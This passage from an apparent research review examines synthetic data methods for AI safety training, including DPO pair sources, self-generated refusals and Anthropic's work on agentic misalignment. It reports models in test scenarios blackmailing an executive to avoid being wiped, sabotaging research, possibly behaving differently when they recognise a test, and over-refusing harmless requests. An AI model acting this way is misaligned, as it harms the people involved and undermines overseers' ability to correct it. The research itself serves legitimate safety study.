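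The fixed apology scored highest overall, which suggests that the test mainly rewards refusal. The apology is also a poor answer to someone in distress, and 2,447 of the examples concern self-harm. General conversation scores did not fall after training, but the researchers did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*Safer-Instruct* argues that starting from real posts gives a wider range of requests than starting from a few seeds, but it does not measure diversity. The range depends on which harms other people have already collected posts about, in this case four categories. The posts may contain personal information, so the researchers restricted access to the dataset. The dataset could also be used to train a harmful model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

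### Rewriting what people wrote

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) stays even closer to its source. A model rewrites each real text just enough to remove something unwanted. The rewritten text $y_i$ must pass a test, $h(y_i) = 1$, while its distance from the original $x_i$, $\Delta(x_i, y_i)$, is kept as small as possible. Because every rewritten text has its own original, the dataset should remain about as varied as before.

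Researchers at Google DeepMind took 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan discussion board notorious for racist and obscene posts and had Gemini Pro 1.5 make them inoffensive. For comparison, they also had Gemini generate 100,000 conversations from a prompt alone.

| Dataset | Average toxicity score | Average overlap of two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| original 4chan messages | 0.19 | 0.0037 |
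| rewritten messages | 0.13 | 0.0038 |
| conversations generated from a prompt | 0.14 | 0.012 |

By this measure, the rewritten messages were almost exactly as varied as the originals, while the generated conversations overlapped about three times as much. Embedding distance also showed the generated conversations to be less varied. Their prompt shows how hard it can be to get variety by asking for it. It includes instructions to be creative and unpredictable and to avoid thumb wrestling as a topic, presumably because Gemini kept producing conversations about it. The comparison would have been stronger if the generated conversations had used random attributes or a memory of earlier topics.

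A polite rewrite can keep the errors of the original. One 4chan user claimed that 49% of people in England are leftists and that none of them voted for Brexit. The published rewrite removes the insult but repeats the false claim in neutral language. Another rewrite turns an angry post about immigration into "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration", which sounds more like a counsellor than either speaker.

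To check whether useful knowledge survived, the researchers trained a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and quizzed it on facts from the originals. It answered 92% correctly. But the prompt that told Gemini to rewrite each message also told it to pick out the facts for the quiz and preserve them, so the quiz couldn't reveal facts that Gemini overlooked. Some of the quiz facts were also doubtful. One was that multinational mining companies operate in Africa, which is true, but the original remark was about where they might move. The researchers scored the toxicity of the rewritten text but did not report it for the trained model's answers.

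The tests on private information are more convincing. Gemini replaced 99% of the identity numbers, passwords and similar details inserted into sentences, while a commercial detection service caught 53%. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on descriptions of invented companies, in which the name of the next chief executive was secret. A model trained on the original text gave the secret name 26% of the time and answered 32% of the questions about public facts. After training on the rewritten text, the model never gave the name and still answered 25% of the public questions. A model trained on text cleaned by the detection service didn't reveal the secrets, but it couldn't answer any of the public questions either.

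Rewriting at scale takes a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third as much as training a model on the same data. The researchers reduced this by fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 examples, after which it removed private details better than the large one.

### Keeping a memory across batches

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) measured how quickly a generator starts repeating itself. They asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times, giving it no record of earlier batches. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-copies of questions from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

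Their method, Dynamic Context Evolution, stores an embedding of every accepted idea. With each new idea, the generator also estimates the probability $P_i$ that another model would suggest the same thing. The script accepts idea $i$ only if

$$P_i < 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{j \in M} \cos(e_i, e_j) \le 0.85,$$

where $M$ is the set of stored ideas. The first condition removes obvious ideas, and the second removes near-copies even if the wording differs. The script also rewrites the prompt for every batch. It lists the ten latest ideas, some from overcrowded areas, and the number in each category, and adds one of four strategies in turn. One strategy asks for ideas in neglected categories. Another sets an extreme constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make.

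Repetition fell to 0% in all three domains. This is unsurprising, because the filter rejects any idea with a similarity above 0.85, the same threshold that defines a near-copy. Filtering alone also reached 0%. The evidence for rewriting the prompt as well is a count of clusters, or groups of related ideas. In the packaging test, the full method produced 18 clusters, and filtering alone produced 9. However, the count depends on the settings used. When smaller clusters were allowed, independent prompting averaged 32.7 clusters, compared with 19.7 for the full method.

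The self-estimates of obviousness are also doubtful. This filter would have rejected 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas from independent prompting, although 826 of those 852 were not near-copies of anything. The estimates were almost unrelated to how typical an idea was, as measured by embedding distance.

Lingo and Chhajer then trained small classifiers to predict each idea's category. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications on a scale from 0 to 100.

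| Domain | Training examples: independent prompting | Training examples: full method | F1: independent prompting | F1: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| packaging | 800 | 760 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| exam questions | 688 | 197 | 33.2 | 1.2 |
| writing prompts | 732 | 196 | 15.0 | 3.6 |

The researchers blame the two poor results on small training sets. When they loosened the similarity limit to 0.90 for exam questions, the score rose to 44.9. But the filters had accepted 919 of 1,000 exam questions, and most dropped out later because their categories had fewer than ten examples. A very varied dataset can have too few examples of each kind for a classifier to learn from. The classifiers' scores are also weak evidence that the data would be useful elsewhere, because the generator wrote the labels and each classifier was tested on held-out examples from its own dataset.

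Naming neglected categories became less useful as the dataset grew. After 950 packaging ideas, the generator had used 707 different category labels, so nearly every category looked neglected. Data Advisor might have had the same problem, since it also relied on a model to name categories and had no fixed list.

### Requirements, risks and evidence

All six methods reduce the work of writing examples, but each needs something else from people or from existing data.

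| Method | What it needs | Main risk | What the researchers tested in trained models | How they measured variety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Advisor | seed prompts and a goal for the dataset | obscure or reworded categories | safety and academic knowledge | distinct-n |
| AttrPrompt | lists of attributes and values | omissions from the lists | topic classification | vocabulary, embeddings, locations |
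| Instruction backtranslation | web text and 3,200 human examples | errors and bias in web text | general helpfulness | verb-noun pairs |
| Safer-Instruct | collections of harmful posts | private information, few kinds of harm | safety and helpfulness | no measure |
| Generative Data Refinement | a real dataset to clean | false claims that survive rewriting | recall of public and private facts | word overlap, embeddings |
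| Dynamic Context Evolution | a description of the domain | odd ideas, too few of each kind | prediction of generated labels | near-copies, clusters |

Every study trained a model, but only *Data Advisor* and *Safer-Instruct* trained chat models on safety data and measured harmful answers. The evidence for the claims about variety comes only from the generated text, except in *AttrPrompt*, which deliberately reduced variety and found that accuracy fell. None of the studies compares these approaches with one another, and their different generators, tasks and tests make it impossible to rank the approaches.

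More variety does not always make generated data better for training. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) adjusted a generator's internal activity to make it write bad answers for training safety classifiers. Only 41 of 136 settings gave better classifiers than ordinary prompting. The successful settings produced varied text that was also on target and coherent, so a gain in one quality could not make up for a serious loss in another.

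For safety data, the methods could be combined. Attributes suit the differences that developers already know about, and a similarity filter helps remove copies with little effort. Real text may contain situations that nobody listed, though rare ones can still take a long time to find. In *Qwen-Scope*, sampling from an existing collection of safety data increased coverage only gradually, especially for the rarest features.

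Counting how many topics from an outside list each method covers would be a fairer test of all these methods than distinct-n. *BARE* (2025) used the 20 topics of a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. In 500 attempts, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B produced posts on 14 of them, while the base version, which lacks that training, covered 19.

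## Comparisons of which model writes the data

A stronger generator clearly helps with ordinary instructions. GPT-3 improved further when a stronger model rewrote the answers in its training data, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answers matters most in preference data. For safety data, most of the evidence favours answers that the target model writes itself, but the best-known experiment exaggerates the difference.

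### Answer pairs from one model or several

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the starting model does. It needs no separate reward model, because the change in each answer's probability serves as its score. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

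$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the frozen copy and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in probability count. The loss starts at about 0.69 and falls as the model learns to separate the two answers, whatever feature it uses to do so.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building the preference pairs for DPO. They first fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples each. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, using general prompts in one set of experiments and safety prompts in the other. The general tests were five multiple-choice benchmarks. For safety, GPT-4o rated answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and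 only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives averages over the six models, with the range in brackets.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | General tests (% correct) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| preferred answer from the original dataset | target model's own | 56.2 | 56.5 (31–69) |
| GPT-4o's | target model's own | 56.5 | 53.8 (30–66) |
| a larger open model's | target model's own | 56.0 | 54.8 (33–69) |
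| best from six models of similar size | worst from the same six | 56.0 | 28.3 (3–45) |
| best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | worst from the same eleven | 56.2 | 22.2 (4–39) |
| original dataset's pairs, with human labels | | 56.7 | 25.7 (4–41) |
| target model's own best | target model's own worst | 56.2 | 14.3 (1–29) |

According to the abstract, data from several models improves general performance, but these averages hardly differ. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense may be insensitive to this kind of training. The only sizeable difference was on TruthfulQA, where training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers gave an average of 52%, compared with 46% for self-written pairs.

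Self-written pairs gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in all six models, and the pattern was similar with prompts from another dataset. But the three worst methods also labelled answers differently. A reward model chose the best and worst answers for the self-written pairs and the two pools, while in the three worst methods a script always labelled the other writer's answer as better. If the target model refused a harmful request and the other writer complied, DPO trained the target model away from refusing.

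The fairer comparison is between the methods that used a reward model. Self-written pairs still did best, with a rate of 14%, but by a much smaller margin. Adding GPT-4o and four larger models to the pool lowered the average rate from 28% to 22%, so answers from stronger models don't necessarily make results worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the advantage of self-written pairs could come from refusing more often.

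They also conclude that models learn safety better from their own output than from human-written examples. Their experiment can't support this, because models wrote all the answers in the safety dataset and people only compared them.

### Differences between the writers

If GPT-4o writes every preferred answer and the target model writes every rejected one, any habit of GPT-4o's shows which answer is preferred. The target model can then lower its training loss by copying GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse. Wang, Chen and colleagues found signs of this. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet the trained models still gave many harmful answers. When the target model wrote both answers in each pair, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

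They also trained a linear classifier, which sorts texts by a weighted sum of their features, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the target model's almost perfectly, but when the target model wrote both answers, the scores of preferred and rejected answers overlapped. Across all models and datasets, harmful answers were least common when the pairs were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very hard to separate may contain little information about safety or have inconsistent labels.

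This shows that a surface difference was available, but not that the target models relied on it. The researchers tried removing three possible differences, one at a time, from pairs that combined the dataset's preferred answers with the target model's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before any change, 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test requests, none of these shifts in the rate is clearly distinguishable from chance. The models may have used a subtler cue, but wrong labels could also explain the failure. Having a reward model check the labels while GPT-4o still writes the preferred answers would help separate the two explanations. The paper describes such a variant, but its full table of safety results doesn't include it.

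### One or several writers in supervised fine-tuning

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025; ACL 2026) used supervised fine-tuning with one answer per question. Schaffelder and Gatt started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 general questions with human-written answers, and kept 13,500 for training. In the single-source version, a Llama 3.1 model rewrote every answer. In the multi-source version, four models, including the same Llama, each answered a quarter of the questions.

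The generators were small (about 8 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The target models were the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, which both already had safety training. The 8-billion version was trained only on data from the small generators.

The table shows three of the outcomes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, in this case human answers held back from training, so lower is better. The harmful answers are responses to 1,120 requests worded to get past safety training. The last column shows how much more often the trained model, acting as a judge, preferred Llama's news summaries to those by other writers. Zero means no preference.

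| Target model and writers of its training data | Perplexity on human text | Harmful answers (%) | Preference for Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8B:** no further training | 8.33 | 38.0 | 0.258 |
| one small model | 11.04 | 66.3 | 0.193 |
| four small models | 6.88 | 59.4 | 0.159 |
| people | 4.34 | 54.5 | −0.013 |
| **70B:** no further training | 5.94 | 14.1 | 0.238 |
| one small model | 6.88 | 64.1 | 0.122 |
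| four small models | 5.11 | 39.6 | 0.115 |
| one medium model | 5.86 | 21.9 | 0.179 |
| four medium models | 4.42 | 28.8 | 0.126 |
| one large model | 5.71 | 30.1 | 0.149 |
| four large models | 4.86 | 50.8 | 0.122 |
| people | 3.68 | 48.4 | 0.060 |

In every comparison, models trained on answers from several generators predicted human text better than models trained on answers from one. Schaffelder and Gatt treat this as evidence that varied sources reduce the narrowing seen in model collapse. They also found that the original Llama models assigned lower probability to the output of the multi-source versions. This is weaker evidence, because text that imitates Qwen or GPT-4o would be less probable under Llama even if it were no more varied.

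Direct measures of diversity gave mixed results. Vocabulary within individual answers was more varied after multi-source training than after single-source training. Across a sample of 100 answers, vocabulary was also more varied for the multi-source 70B model, but slightly less varied for the multi-source 8B model. Diversity of meaning hardly changed. All the versions used the same questions, so having several writers could not fill gaps in the subjects covered.

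Using four generators instead of one reduced harmful answers when the generators were small, but increased them when the generators were medium or large, from 30% to 51% in the large case. The researchers suggest that large models differ in how they refuse, so combining their data gives conflicting training signals. Moving from one generator to four also introduced three new models each time, so one unsuitable generator could be responsible for the increase.

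Models trained on human-written answers predicted human text best but became considerably less safe. On a second test with 886 plainly worded harmful requests, the 8B model gave harmful answers 47% of the time after training on human data, compared with 4% and 2% for the single-source and multi-source versions. Dolly isn't safety data, so this result shows how easily ordinary fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training but doesn't show how well human-written refusals would work. The human-trained model's answers were also much more poorly written, which the researchers argue makes them less useful to someone with harmful aims.

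After training on human text, the 8B judge chose each writer's summaries, including the human ones, about half the time. The training appears to have removed its preference for Llama's writing, but a judge that could no longer compare summaries would produce the same result. For the 70B model, human data reduced the preference most, and multi-source data reduced it slightly more than single-source data.

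### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. In DPO, a model learns from the contrast between two answers, so a difference between writers matters if one writer's answers tend to be chosen and the other's rejected. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, the writer varied from one question to the next, and there were no rejected answers. A model trained on a mixture of styles can't reduce its loss simply by moving from one writer's style to another's.

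The main outcomes also differ. Schaffelder and Gatt found benefits mainly in how well models predict human text, which *More is Less* did not measure. Both studies measured harmful answers, but *More is Less* did so after training intended to improve safety, and Schaffelder and Gatt did so after training on general questions. Their results still partly agree, because combining medium or large generators made the 70B model less safe. The results for small generators were the opposite, so neither study supports a general rule about the number of sources.

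Developers who want preference data from several models could reduce the risk by taking both answers in each pair from the same model and changing the model from pair to pair. Neither study tested this.

### A model's own answers or a teacher's

Later experiments on reasoning models more directly compare safety data written by the model itself with data written by a teacher model. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told each target model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its reasoning and answer, and used a classifier to remove unsafe results. They then trained the model on these examples without the instruction, and on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

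ThinkSafe's safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the rate of refusals on XSTest's harmless requests, so lower is better. For Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe lowered the score from 22.6% to 5.1% and raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 77.2%. SafeChain, a dataset of a larger teacher model's answers, raised the safety score to 31.6%. ThinkSafe had the best score in six of seven models. In the seventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the teacher-written dataset STAR-1 did better (13.6% against 19.1%) but left the model worse at reasoning.

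The instruction to refuse was essential. When the researchers only filtered Qwen3-8B's uninstructed answers, its safety score got slightly worse. They also swapped data between two models of similar size from different families. Qwen's data lowered the smallest DeepSeek model's safety score by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 for its own data (lower is safer). But both models lost reasoning ability after the swap, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. Self-written data therefore has a more consistent advantage in preserving other abilities than in improving safety.

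Self-written data can also lead to less over-refusal than a teacher's data. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an image-reasoning model on the same inputs, one with a teacher's answers and one with the model's own. When the model wrote its own answers, they guided the reasoning and answer stages separately. Both versions resisted nearly all attacks. The teacher-trained version refused 71.7% of harmless but sensitive-looking requests and the self-trained version refused 55.9%, both well above the original model's 30.7%.

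Bilibili, a Chinese video company, made a similar comparison between human-written refusals and refusals its model wrote under instruction. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using each kind as the preferred answer in DPO pairs. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them led it to refuse more and forget other abilities. The company chose the model-written refusals but gives no figures for the comparison.

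Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that some of the ability lost in safety training comes from using fixed examples, even when the target model wrote them. They trained models on answers the models generated anew at each step, with a frozen copy as teacher, and report a better balance of safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe's, especially in small models.

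### Regenerating safety data for later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data such as mathematics can weaken its earlier safety training. Mixing in the original safety data helps, but developers rarely publish it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model write a replacement. For each of 38 safety subjects, they prompt it to repeat a request it supposedly refused, and it makes one up. They collect the model's answers, filter out unsuitable requests, and use a classifier to find unsafe answers, which the model rewrites as refusals. These examples make up 10% of the data for the new task.

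The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, before and after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | Before | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original safety data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 31.6 | not public | 0.6 |
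| Qwen2.5 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 42.2 | not public | 10.7 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 45.5 | 12.8 | 43.4 | not public | 13.7 |

GR-SAP matched the original data on OLMo 2, the only model for which that comparison was possible. It usually lowered accuracy on the new task by less than one percentage point. Using BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data, even though the researchers had removed the examples labelled unsafe. Using a published safety dataset without testing its effect is therefore risky.

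Most of the improvement came from the classifier's judgement rather than from the model's own natural answers. For Llama 3, adding the raw self-written data lowered the harmful-answer rate only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.6%. The reward model played a similar role in *More is Less*, where it selected the self-written pairs.

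The classifier's mistakes matter. Fang and colleagues include Llama 3's agreement to describe a murder scene for a crime novel among their examples of unsafe answers. Turning such answers into refusals could lower the harmful-answer rate while making the model less useful to novelists, but they did not measure over-refusal. More safety data was also not always better. When they raised its share from 10% to 30% while training Llama 3 on mathematics, harmful answers on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

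*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models gradually became more willing to comply with harmful requests during repeated self-training in which the model being trained was also the teacher. Neither fine-tuning on the initial teacher's answers nor repeated training with that teacher frozen had this effect. Developers who regenerate safety data after every update could therefore have a fixed earlier version of the model write it.

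## Evidence from a developer's own models

Most of the experiments above used small open models, but in May 2026 Anthropic published a fairly detailed account of its work on models that it deploys. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used generated data to correct a dangerous behaviour in its Claude models, and also covers versions of the data that worked badly.

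### Agentic misalignment

Agentic misalignment is harmful action that a model takes on its own, in a test scenario, to protect its goals or avoid replacement. The model works as an agent, using tools such as email with little supervision. In the best-known scenario, Claude handles a company's email and has the stated goal of serving American interests. Its instructions are only to read the emails and reply appropriately. It reads that an executive called Kyle will soon wipe it, with his superiors' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude fails the test if it uses the affair to blackmail him. In two other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful option.

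Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the failures of the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, so they think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They also note that misalignment fell during later reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence, because the training tasks in that experiment were meant to reduce harm, so it would not have shown a side effect of training for coding or mathematics.

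### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

To fill the gap, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant did not act unethically, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Although these scenarios closely resembled the test, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well.

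The researchers then used context distillation, generating new answers with an added instruction. The best of several instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, reject deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size (tokens) | Misalignment rate (%) |
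|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22 |
| test-like scenarios, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15 |
| test-like scenarios, answers written under the best instruction | 30 million | about 3 |
| the same, with more data | 85 million | about 1 |
| advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. In one, written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships weighs its goals against the chance to sabotage a rival system and decides not to do it. In the other, written under the instruction, an assistant lists its obligations, calls the measure of its performance unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Both act acceptably, but the second gives fuller ethical reasons. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. They got similar results after cutting the datasets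 to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement. That check doesn't address possible differences in the answers' length or tone.

As with red-teaming prompts, a model trained this way may handle only scenarios like the test. Anthropic trained two deployed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

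### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The dataset in the last row of the table looks very different from the test. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude has no tools, and its own survival is not at stake. In one case, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can authorise a response. Claude declines to pick a new limit, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

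The researchers generated the dataset in six steps:

1. They divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Claude invents situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the user's message and a system prompt.
4. Claude reviews the draft and rewrites it, removing common patterns such as users who introduce themselves by name.
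5. Claude answers under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

The misalignment rate was 2% without step 4, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result, and 19% without step 6, the final rewrite. Kutasov and colleagues describe that rewrite as a 19-fold improvement, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full dataset, although their introduction reports zero.

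The 19% figure is surprising because those answers still had the added instruction in step 5. An added instruction produced most of the improvement on test-like scenarios but achieved almost nothing on advice without the rewrite. Advice may need to spell out its principles more fully before a model applies them to its own conduct, but the instructions also differed, and nobody has separated the two explanations. The rewrite closely resembles the revision step in the original Constitutional AI, but uses a whole section of a constitution instead of a short principle.

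The small effect of step 4 applies only to these three scenarios, so more realistic prompts could still help elsewhere. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more situations, the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the blackmail rate, since neither dataset imitates that assessment.

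### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Anthropic also tried to change what the model had learned about AI before its chat training. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble web documents or stories rather than chat transcripts. The model learns to predict these texts, as it does with real web pages. Anthropic's documents included blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well.

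To keep the documents varied, Claude lists about a hundred types of document and divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It writes several documents for each subtype in one context, so its input for each new document includes the earlier ones. Another instance reviews and rewrites each draft, and a final scoring step removes documents that conflict with the constitution. The prompts also include instructions to write some critical documents and to avoid overused names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. These measures combine ideas from AttrPrompt and Data Advisor, but Kutasov and colleagues give no diversity score, so it is unclear how well the measures worked.

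Training on a large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%. The starting rates are higher than Sonnet 4's because these models had only a little general chat training. Rates kept falling as the datasets grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller sets also had a slightly different mix of documents. Because blackmail still occurred in almost one run in five at best, Anthropic uses documents alongside other training.

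The researchers converted the same documents into questions and answers to test whether the format mattered. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations further reduced blackmail and other failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

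Later training could erase these gains. The researchers tested this by putting four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with document training, through reinforcement learning. The document-trained versions kept their advantage. But all the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when later training rewards something else. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

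In a separate experiment, the developer added unused tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the reinforcement learning tasks. Misalignment fell faster by a small but significant margin, even though the users' requests had not changed.

### How much one company's account can establish

Anthropic has used these techniques in every deployed model since Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that the data is practical at full scale. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but it also had other changes to its data, training tasks and rewards. The controlled comparisons on Sonnet 4 and smaller models are better evidence of what the data itself causes, though Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the effects change with scale.

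Anthropic published many of its prompts, but not the training sets or the intermediate models. Claude wrote the scenarios and answers, and rewrote them to match a constitution that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also chose the tests, so a misunderstanding that Claude and its developers share could go uncorrected at every step. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that another laboratory's models might respond differently to the same data.

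### Model spec midtraining

Researchers can check part of this work through experiments on open models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, adds a stage after pretraining and before fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on generated documents that discuss its constitution, which the paper calls a model spec.

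In the first demonstration, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expresses these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The documents had influenced which general value each model learned from the same ambiguous examples.

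For agentic misalignment, the researchers wrote a spec on why fear of termination can distort judgement, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short chats, quite unlike the test. The table compares average misalignment rates, with deliberative alignment's fine-tuning stage as a baseline.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 68 | 54 |
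| fine-tuning on reasoning and answers (deliberative alignment) | 48 | 14 |
| midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining's advantage shrank as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning eventually did as well without midtraining as with it. Both rates were then close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. Midtraining is therefore most clearly useful when example conversations are scarce.

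Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its own safety policy to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules instead reduced it to 2%. The two longer specs were the same length, so the content of the explanations probably mattered.

### Stress tests with conflicting examples

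Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran the most thorough public test of whether such effects hold up. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading ships' crews to voyages. Under one set of rules, the charter, priority among qualified crews goes to those that have had less work, while under the alternative the cheapest crew gets the job. The invented setting limits interference from what models already know.

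The researchers generated matching sets of documents about charter-following clerks and profit-seeking clerks. After midtraining on one set, or on unrelated text, each model was given general instruction training and then trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, both rules always favoured the same crew, so the examples didn't reveal which rule to follow. In other versions, the rules clearly conflicted in 164 of the examples (2%), and the clerk followed one particular rule. The final test used only cases where the rules conflicted. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew after midtraining with a budget of 190 million tokens.

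| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous: charter / cheapest (%) | 164 examples favour the cheapest: charter / cheapest (%) | 164 examples favour the charter: charter / cheapest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

With ambiguous examples, the documents had a very large effect, as in the cheese experiment. But 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the charter-trained model's behaviour, and increasing the midtraining budget to a billion tokens raised its charter choices only from 13% to 17%. Baines and colleagues write that the preference reversed in both directions, but their figures don't quite support this, because the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice.

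The result is less strange than the comparison of 164 examples with millions of tokens suggests, because the other 8,028 fine-tuning examples fit both rules and only the 164 distinguished them. Still, real training data could easily contain a few unintended examples that reward the wrong motive. Asking the models about the charter would not have revealed the change, since those trained with and without the 164 examples knew it and endorsed it about equally. In Anthropic's experiments, models that gave better answers about the constitution also blackmailed less, but this result shows that after further training, a model's behaviour can differ from its stated values.

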